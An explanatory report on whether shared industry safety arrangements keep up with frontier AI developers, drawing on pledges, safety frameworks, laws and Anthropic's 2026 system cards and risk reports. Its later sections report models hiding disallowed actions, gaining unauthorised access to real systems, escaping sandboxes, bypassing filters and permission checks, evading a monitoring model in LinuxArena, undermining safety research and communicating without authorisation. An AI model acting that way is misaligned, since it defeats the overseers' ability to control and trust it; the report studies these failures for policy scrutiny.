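# Can shared safety measures in the AI industry keep pace with competing frontier developers?

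## The question and the mechanisms companies share

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. They compete for customers, investment and staff, but they also share some safety arrangements. They have signed joint pledges, follow similar written policies on dangerous capabilities, exchange warnings through an industry body, and publish test results when they release a model. The question is whether these arrangements are adequate, and whether they can stay adequate while the models improve and the companies race one another. No single company can settle this by behaving well, because the answer depends on what the companies do as a group.

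A pandemic that someone engineered with a model's help, or a cyberattack that a model carried out on its own, would hurt people who never bought anything from the company that built the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, treat this as an ordinary market failure, because the developer bears only part of the harm to society. A hazard externality is the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others, and that the developer therefore does not count.

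A single careful company can leave most of the industry's risk in place. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 9.6 percent. If one of the five becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls to about 7.8 percent, and that company's own staff and customers are still exposed to all of the remaining risk. The benefit could be even smaller because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals.

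It could also be better, since good practice sometimes spreads. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed written safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the protection comes from this spread, so collective safety mechanisms matter. These are arrangements meant to hold several developers to the same practice, such as a joint pledge, a shared standard or a common evaluator.

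### One model, from training to release

A developer first trains a neural network on enormous amounts of text, code and images, using specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that this stage costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the most advanced models. The developer then trains the model further for particular tasks. At that point it may have a system more capable than any the public can use, and few outsiders can examine it.

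What happens next depends on the company's safety framework, its written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, has a threshold labelled High for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help a "novice", someone with only basic relevant training, create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021. Testers can check for this by asking the model questions designed by biologists, or by running uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices.

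If the model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI's policy is to hold it back until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter on dangerous requests, a limit on who may use it, or protection against theft. A higher threshold, Critical, covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and requires safeguards while the model is still in development. Such rules are called if-then commitments, and they have already led developers to add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers did so as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold.

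When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card. The card describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and known problems.

The company that wants to sell the model also has the most control over each of these steps. It writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate that last decision before release. They add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it once was.

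### The pledges, the Forum and the frameworks

| Mechanism | Began | Members | Legal force | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Seven companies at the launch | Voluntary | Largely dormant; the Seoul signatories adopted the same practices |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, then 20 from February 2025 | Voluntary | Still the basis for many frameworks; uptake incomplete |
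| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founders; others later | Voluntary | Active |
| Safety frameworks | September 2023 | Twelve companies by December 2025 | Voluntary at first; some laws now require one | Active, with frequent revisions |

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight promises that the Biden administration had negotiated. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies would attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters), reward outsiders who report weaknesses, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The other two promises were to research societal risks and to use AI on problems such as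 cancer and climate change. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market.

Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or when a developer should publish a model's weights. Once the weights are published, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can download it, and its developer can no longer control its use. A company could therefore run every test, get an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight promises.

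The signatories meant the promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The United States still had no such federal law in September 2026, when senators were negotiating one. The commitments therefore arguably still stand on paper, though their text is in an archive of the Biden White House website.

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats all eight White House practices almost word for word and adds risk thresholds. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. If no mitigation could keep the risk below that point, the company would, in the extreme,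 "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That is the strongest sentence in any of these pledges, but the signatories kept considerable discretion over how to apply it. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20. The signatories each promised to publish a framework, and 12 had done so by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

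The Frontier Model Forum is the only standing organisation among these mechanisms. The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported its announcement by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House event. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum runs working groups on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, funds outside research through an AI Safety Fund, and writes guidance on good practice.

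The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete product is an agreement on sharing information, which all its member firms had signed by March 2025, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions); attempts to break into or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders must rely on the Forum's account of how much they have helped.

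In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet said they would also use the Frontier Model Forum to share information about Chinese-linked attempts to steal their technology. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) presents this as rivals becoming friends. This is the easiest sort of cooperation, since each company loses when thieves copy its models and none has to slow down to help the others. The following month the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that information sharing and incident reporting are separate tools, and that confusing them produces mechanisms too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight. By its own account, the Forum mainly provides a channel for warnings, and it describes no power to delay a member's release.

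Shared practice is most detailed in the companies' safety frameworks, though the frameworks differ in what they cover. METR compared all twelve and found that every company describes safeguards for releasing a model and some form of accountability, and eleven describe how they protect model weights against theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. The companies most often name biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as dangers.

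The frameworks differ more in what they require when a model is judged dangerous than in their headings. According to the comparison by Bengio and colleagues, Meta's framework rules out releasing a model at its "high" risk level and stops development at "critical", while Nvidia's highest risk score leads to a detailed assessment and a decision by an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee. The frameworks also typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits common in aviation and nuclear power, so it is hard to tell whether two companies accept the same level of danger.

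Seventeen Chinese companies also made safety promises through an industry alliance in December 2024, at least 20 developers have published reports under a voluntary G7 scheme, and a Joint Commitment followed in September 2026.

### Laws as the alternative

A law binds every developer it covers within a territory, whether or not the company has agreed to it. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). They can show compliance by following a voluntary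 code of practice or by other means. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for the most advanced providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). California's frontier transparency law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it since January 2026. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury (National Law Review). New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws too (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*). These state laws may not last, because Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate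 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### What keeping pace would mean

A company and its critics could mean different things by "keeping pace". It helps to split the idea into coverage, speed and cost, because a mechanism can do well on one and fail on another.

Coverage means that a mechanism reaches every developer whose models could do the damage. A signature is weak evidence of this, since six of the 20 Seoul signatories have no framework. Some developers never signed, including DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model caused a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price in early 2025. The definition of "frontier AI" that the Seoul signatories used also leaves a gap, because it includes only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The level at which a model can help someone build a weapon stays roughly the same as the most advanced models improve,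 so a developer some months behind the leaders could cross that level and still fall outside the definition.

Unlike a voluntary pledge, a law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, though only within its jurisdiction. Meta does not appear among the signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both must still demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by other means.

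Speed here means whether the rules change as fast as the models do. Bengio and colleagues observe that capabilities improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. They give the example of some governments' practice of deciding which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them. This rule aged quickly because developers learned to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers. California addresses the problem with an annual review of the law's definitions, including that of "frontier model", according to ZwillGen.

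Companies can move much faster. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and 2026. The comparison that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026 described version 2.2, and Anthropic issued version 3.0 that same month. But frequent revision does not prove that a company is keeping up, because it can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one. The better check is whether a suitable safeguard was in place before a model with the dangerous ability went into use.

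One test of a shared safety mechanism is whether companies stick to it when doing so hurts their business. Publishing a framework requires little sacrifice, and sharing jailbreaks helps every company that takes part. But a company that holds back a finished model while a rival releases a similar one could lose its market position, and the Seoul promise not to deploy was written for that situation. How companies behave when less is at stake is weak evidence of whether they would keep that promise. Even in those easier cases, companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, according to one study that Bengio and colleagues cite.

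The same test applies to laws, and the result depends partly on the size of the penalty. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. A single fine of that size is negligible next to a training run that costs hundreds of millions, though bad publicity and repeated violations would add to the penalty. The EU can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined as much as €600 million, enough to weigh against the profit from an early release. *Brussels responds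 to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission announced a team of just 38 people to enforce these rules, so the deterrent also depends on how likely a developer thinks the team is to find a violation.

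## What system cards admit about industry-wide safety

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The company withheld it from general release and gave it to selected partners for cyber defence, but still published a system card. In the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic explained its decisions under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low". A few lines later, it said it was "alarming" that the world was moving quickly towards superhuman systems "without stronger mechanisms in place for ensuring adequate safety across the industry".

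The low rating covers that month's models and the warning concerns later ones, so the two views are consistent. Anthropic, a frontier developer, warned that collective safety mechanisms were too weak for the systems it expected itself and the rest of the industry to build.

### Why Anthropic was alarmed

In rare cases, Anthropic had seen its models take actions that it clearly disallowed, and in even rarer cases a model seemed to hide them on purpose. Its case studies include a model hiding a way around its permissions and a model hiding that it had access to the correct answer to a task. Yet Anthropic also described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by "essentially all available measures", meaning that it behaved as intended more reliably than any predecessor. A better-aligned model can still pose more risk if it is also more capable, because it does more damage when it goes wrong.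 If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but each incident is ten times as harmful, the expected harm is five times as great. Anthropic wrote that without further progress its methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems.

Late in the evaluation, Anthropic also discovered oversights in its own checks that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do and of relying too much on monitoring their written reasoning. Staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review, the company's first such review. Anthropic found some of the problems in its safety processes only after that internal use began, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

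Anthropic was also running out of useful tests. Mythos Preview saturated many of those the company could score objectively, meaning that the model scored so close to the maximum that the results no longer showed how capable it was. That left Anthropic with trends in performance, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective".

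The consequences are clearest for automated research, where the worry is that AI could speed up its own development. Anthropic's capability threshold was a model that compresses two years of progress into one. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend, so the company had to decide whether AI was the cause. It concluded that other factors were, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Mowshowitz's review of the card, *Claude Mythos*, points out how little this counted towards the threshold. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity increase roughly ten times larger than the one it saw. The verdict therefore depends on an estimate of how much individual productivity adds to overall progress, and a different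 estimate could reverse it.

For biology, Anthropic had to interpret its own rule. Its threshold for novel weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" capable groups, such as expert-backed teams, to make them. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met it, just by making such teams more productive. It argued that this reading did not capture the danger it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. That may well be right, since a search engine also makes weapons scientists more productive, but Anthropic wrote the rule, applied it and decided what it had meant.

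In May, a month after the card appeared, an outside reviewer, METR (2026), found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its similar February judgment that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had seen some unpublished material and still found significant problems with the rigour of the overall argument.

These reasons all come from inside Anthropic, so they are not direct evidence about other developers. The problem of saturated tests is the easiest to generalise to the whole industry, because any company with an equally capable model and similar tests will have the same trouble. Rare misbehaviour probably occurs in rivals' models too, to the extent that they are trained in similar ways. The late oversights are harder to generalise because they were failures of one company's procedure. Another company could have been more careful, or could have made worse mistakes without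 publishing them. Reliance on judgment starts as a problem within each company, but competition can make it a collective one, because every developer has a commercial reason to favour release when test results are unclear.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers all its models together, distinguishes "marginal" from "absolute" risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers. Absolute risk is the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. Estimating absolute risk is useful because a company cannot then excuse a dangerous model on the ground that a rival's is just as bad. But the estimate assumes a hypothetical industry, so it cannot measure the risk from actual developers.

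### From "very low" to "low"

For the next four months Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions with catastrophic results, at "very low". Anthropic (2026) gave that rating to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with stricter safeguards for the public and looser ones for approved users. The card's summary gave the rating as "low" until the company corrected it on 25 June to match the detailed section. On 30 June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, a less capable model, rated the risk "very low" but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relied on the Fable 5 rating and reported no new concerning alignment properties.

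Six days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three incidents, and in August the company found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

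The fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The following month Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which focused on Opus 4.6 and rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". The company did not know about this relevant incident when it made that assessment. That lack of knowledge is a more serious weakness than the choice of adjective, because the rating depends on how much the developer knows about what its models have done.

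On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported another case. In nine of its 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately switched on internet access in these runs.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then raised the misalignment rating to "low" in August. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeated the company's explanation that the incident disclosures had increased its uncertainty, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The incidents were new evidence about how much Anthropic could miss, even if they revealed little about its models' goals. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats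 with its bioweapon filters off* therefore draws too sharp a distinction when it describes the change as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence.

Other ratings had moved as well.

| Risk | February 2026 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Threshold not crossed; less confidence than for any earlier model | Low |
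| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Threshold not crossed, with some uncertainty |

The rating for known weapons rose after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. The post says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", and Anthropic wrote in September that it "continue[d]" to assess that risk as low, but in February the company had called it "very low". None of the ratings has gone above "low", and these summaries give no published probabilities for the terms, so it is hard to say how much extra danger each step represents.

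The September card also shows how Anthropic decides that a warning sign is tolerable. In a test called LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a second, monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had meanwhile switched to a stronger monitor, which missed Mythos 5.1 in 22 percent of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9 percent with it. The older monitor had missed Mythos Preview in 15 percent of attempts in both settings. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining its oversight. The same numbers could be read as less reassuring, since the rate without extended reasoning rose by almost half despite the stronger monitor.

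Anthropic's monitoring of real use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching other agents with permission checks disabled. In each case, the model was trying to finish the user's task. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, but at that rate a million completions could contain almost a hundred of them.

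The industry-wide warning is much harder to find in September. The card for the 5.1 models has no section on the release decision, where the warning appeared in April, and its executive summary and risk findings cover only Anthropic's models. This may be because the company had become less worried about the speed of progress. In April it had tied the warning to capabilities continuing to advance rapidly, but by September it believed that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and that progress had since returned to its earlier pace. That earlier pace was already fast, however, and the company did not indicate that stronger collective mechanisms had appeared since April.

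Anthropic continued to address industry-wide safety in other documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, opens with recommendations for industry-wide safety. The February Risk Report compared each risk with those recommendations under a separate heading. The August report's chapter on misalignment goes from the section on other models to an appendix without that heading, though the comparison may have moved elsewhere in the 186-page document. Anthropic seems to have turned a blunt warning in a system card into standing policy recommendations, and not to have repeated the warning where a reader of the September card would look first.

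The November cards for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 kept the misalignment rating at "low". Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 broke out of its test environments less often in controlled trials. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but says such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes". He had quoted the April warning about the industry with approval, but no heading in his section-by-section review mentions a renewed one.

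Mowshowitz objects more strongly to Anthropic's finding that the model does not cross the threshold for automated research. A few days before his review, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold in September was a sustained doubling caused by AI. METR's central estimate is just below that threshold and its upper estimate is well above it, so the finding depends largely on how Anthropic handles uncertainty.

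The tests behind the misalignment rating are also becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test, and acted on it, in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The company published the frequency but little or nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

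### What rivals' documents can show

If Anthropic's problems are industry-wide, they should also appear in other companies' documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* partly checks this by comparing that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula, the Norwegian research institute that produced the analysis, assessed how open and verifiable the documents were but did not test the models.

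They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings the public cannot use. The cards from OpenAI and Google had similar limitations. Anthropic provided more information than either rival about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training. But it had stopped publishing some details about contaminated data.

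Simula's most worrying finding is that some safety results got worse. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks by working against attempts to test it. The model was also worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic reported all of this but, in Simula's view, did so quietly and under a reassuring headline. The absolute rate could still be small after a sevenfold increase, so the ratio alone does not show how dangerous the model is.

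Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the pattern extends across frontier developers. This is the best available support for Anthropic's inference that the industry shares its troubles, though it rests on only a few companies' own documents. OpenAI has also admitted an oversight much like Anthropic's. According to an OpenAI report that US congressman Casar cites in a letter to Anthropic, an internal team noticed models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated the significance.

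Simula's findings on Google concern how far outsiders can verify the results and include no comparable admission of a specific incident. The comparison also does not show whether Google or OpenAI has ever warned, as Anthropic did, that safety across the industry is inadequate.

Simula did not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. According to METR, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI still lacked even the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Meta and xAI have published frameworks describing what they intend to do, but only a report on a particular model can show what went wrong with it.

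Counting admissions would be a poor way to rank developers. Anthropic publishes system cards of two hundred pages or more and separate risk reports, so the public knows more about its failures than about most rivals'. A company that tested or published less would have fewer known failures. This gives developers a competitive reason to disclose less, unless customers, investors or regulators treat silence as a bad sign.

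### What an admission proves

The case for taking Anthropic at its word starts with disclosures it had little to gain from making. Its August Risk Report revealed, according to The Next Web, that contractors held 133 million chats with its models while the biological weapons filters were off. Anthropic also revealed that an improper access path stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, Mythos Preview was available through it without filters that block dangerous biology. Mowshowitz, who dismissed later ratings as vibes, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed alarming things it "did not have to disclose", and that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. He adds the necessary condition that Anthropic has not left out the worst.

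There is also some evidence from inside the company that the warning was not purely a public relations exercise. Mowshowitz's review of the April card reproduces an exchange in which Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who worked on the card, said that his early drafts were "more blunt". He had wanted readers' main takeaway to be that the safety failures of 2026 did not bode well for handling superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Thomas said he had only a small share of the editorial control, so his remarks are evidence of one author's beliefs, not those of the company's leaders.

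The specific disclosures are much stronger evidence than the general warning about the industry, because they describe events that investigators can check and they exposed the company to questions from Congress. The warning included no rival's name, date or commitment from Anthropic, so a company could have written it with little risk whether or not it was true. However, not all of the specific disclosures are voluntary, because California's SB 53 requires some incident reports.

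Anthropic could itself benefit from "stronger mechanisms". It already employs evaluators, publishes risk reports and maintains a compliance framework for the laws of California and the European Union. If a law required the same of everyone, the extra cost would fall mostly on companies that do less, including small entrants. Anthropic has also lobbied openly. In June, two months after the warning, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework written mainly for the US federal government, in which it argued that no single actor could build society's resilience to biological and cyber attacks.

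The company's safeguards can also serve its commercial interests, because a restriction that can slow a dangerous race can also simply slow a competitor. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic added countermeasures to stop rivals from using Fable 5 for work relevant to training frontier models. Simula separately criticised a background measure that reduced these models' performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users, and may be describing the same restriction.

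The warning can be self-interested and still be true. A developer that sincerely believed in the hazard externality would lobby for much the same law as a cynical one, with rules that bind everyone. The two would differ over rules that hurt their own interests. Anthropic's support for such a rule, such as one giving an outside body the power to block its releases, would be much better evidence of sincerity than its support for more transparency.

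On the harshest reading, developers admit the dangers instead of acting on them. After calling the situation alarming, Anthropic released Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within about seven months. It raised its misalignment rating in August and released its most capable public model so far on 1 September. Casar complained that Anthropic did not say in its reply to him whether it would guarantee that the incidents could not recur, or whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had such guardrails. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, made a related charge about the technical work in the exchange with Thomas. He argued that developers see signs of strange, unintended goals, retrain the model until the signs disappear, and then call the result aligned.

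In its February Risk Report, Anthropic judged that the benefits to society of continuing to develop and deploy its models outweighed the harms, because this work kept the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safer practices workable and informing the world about AI. If that is right, publishing warnings is part of the benefit that justifies building the models. But the argument gets no weaker as the warnings get worse, so a company could use it to justify almost any release, provided that it rated its own risks as low and kept publishing.

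The record does not completely fit this reading. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, strengthened its monitoring and searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for further incidents. But it noted in the April card that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model, and Mowshowitz found it alarming that the framework had failed to flag such an obvious danger. The biggest sacrifice for safety in this record was therefore discretionary, and the company could decide differently next time. These measures also applied only to Anthropic's own models, although the warning was about every developer's models.

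The warning would bind Anthropic only if the company stated in its safety framework what it will do when rivals are less careful. The July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy has an appendix on this subject, titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

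## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

In that appendix, Anthropic makes promises that depend on how its competitors behave. If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

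These promises to delay do not cover a close rival with an equally capable model and weak safeguards, the situation in which competitive pressure is strongest. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but it has not promised to. The promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies only by crossing Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which means either that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or that AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help a team design a new pathogen but could not automate research would trigger neither promise.

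An adjustment clause is a passage in a safety framework that lets a company change its requirements in response to what rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen frameworks that developers had published by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's) explicitly or implicitly measured the developer's risk against its rivals' models. xAI had a framework by then but is not on the paper's list.

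| Developer | Version | Operative words | What the passage allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2, May 2025, since replaced | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Weaker safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Falling short of its own recommendations for the industry |
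| OpenAI | April 2025 | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Weaker safeguards, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "may be adjusted if our understanding of the risks changes" | Weaker security if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | A lower risk rating if the danger exists without Meta's model |

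### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The company widened the exception in October 2024 and kept that change in version 2.2.

Version 2.2 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of a higher level, and if tests could not show it was safely below the threshold, Anthropic had to treat it as above. If a model needed Level 3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could first use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or having a weaker model handle a dangerous subject. If the substitutes were not good enough, it had to withdraw the model and offer a less capable one.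 If the weakness was in protection against theft, it had to delete the model's weights. It also had to pause training of any model of equal or greater capability until Level 3 security was in place.

Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely, and a footnote to the sentence on how it could change the policy allowed an exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards on the ground that it would be adding little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise to pause was therefore always conditional, but that Anthropic gave the impression it was binding and did not correct that impression.

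### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of announcing that it was using the footnote. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped capability thresholds would make clear when other companies and governments should also act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly, and it seemed that the higher levels of protection might be impossible for one company to reach alone. RAND, a research organisation, had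 described its own most demanding security standard as "currently not possible".

The new policy therefore separates unilateral commitments, which Anthropic promises to keep regardless of what its rivals do, from recommendations for the whole industry. The comparison below uses version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current in August 2026.

| Dangerous capability | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
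|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
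| Sabotage by misaligned models | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in its Risk Reports | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating research | Ambitious security projects, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments and outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the models themselves |

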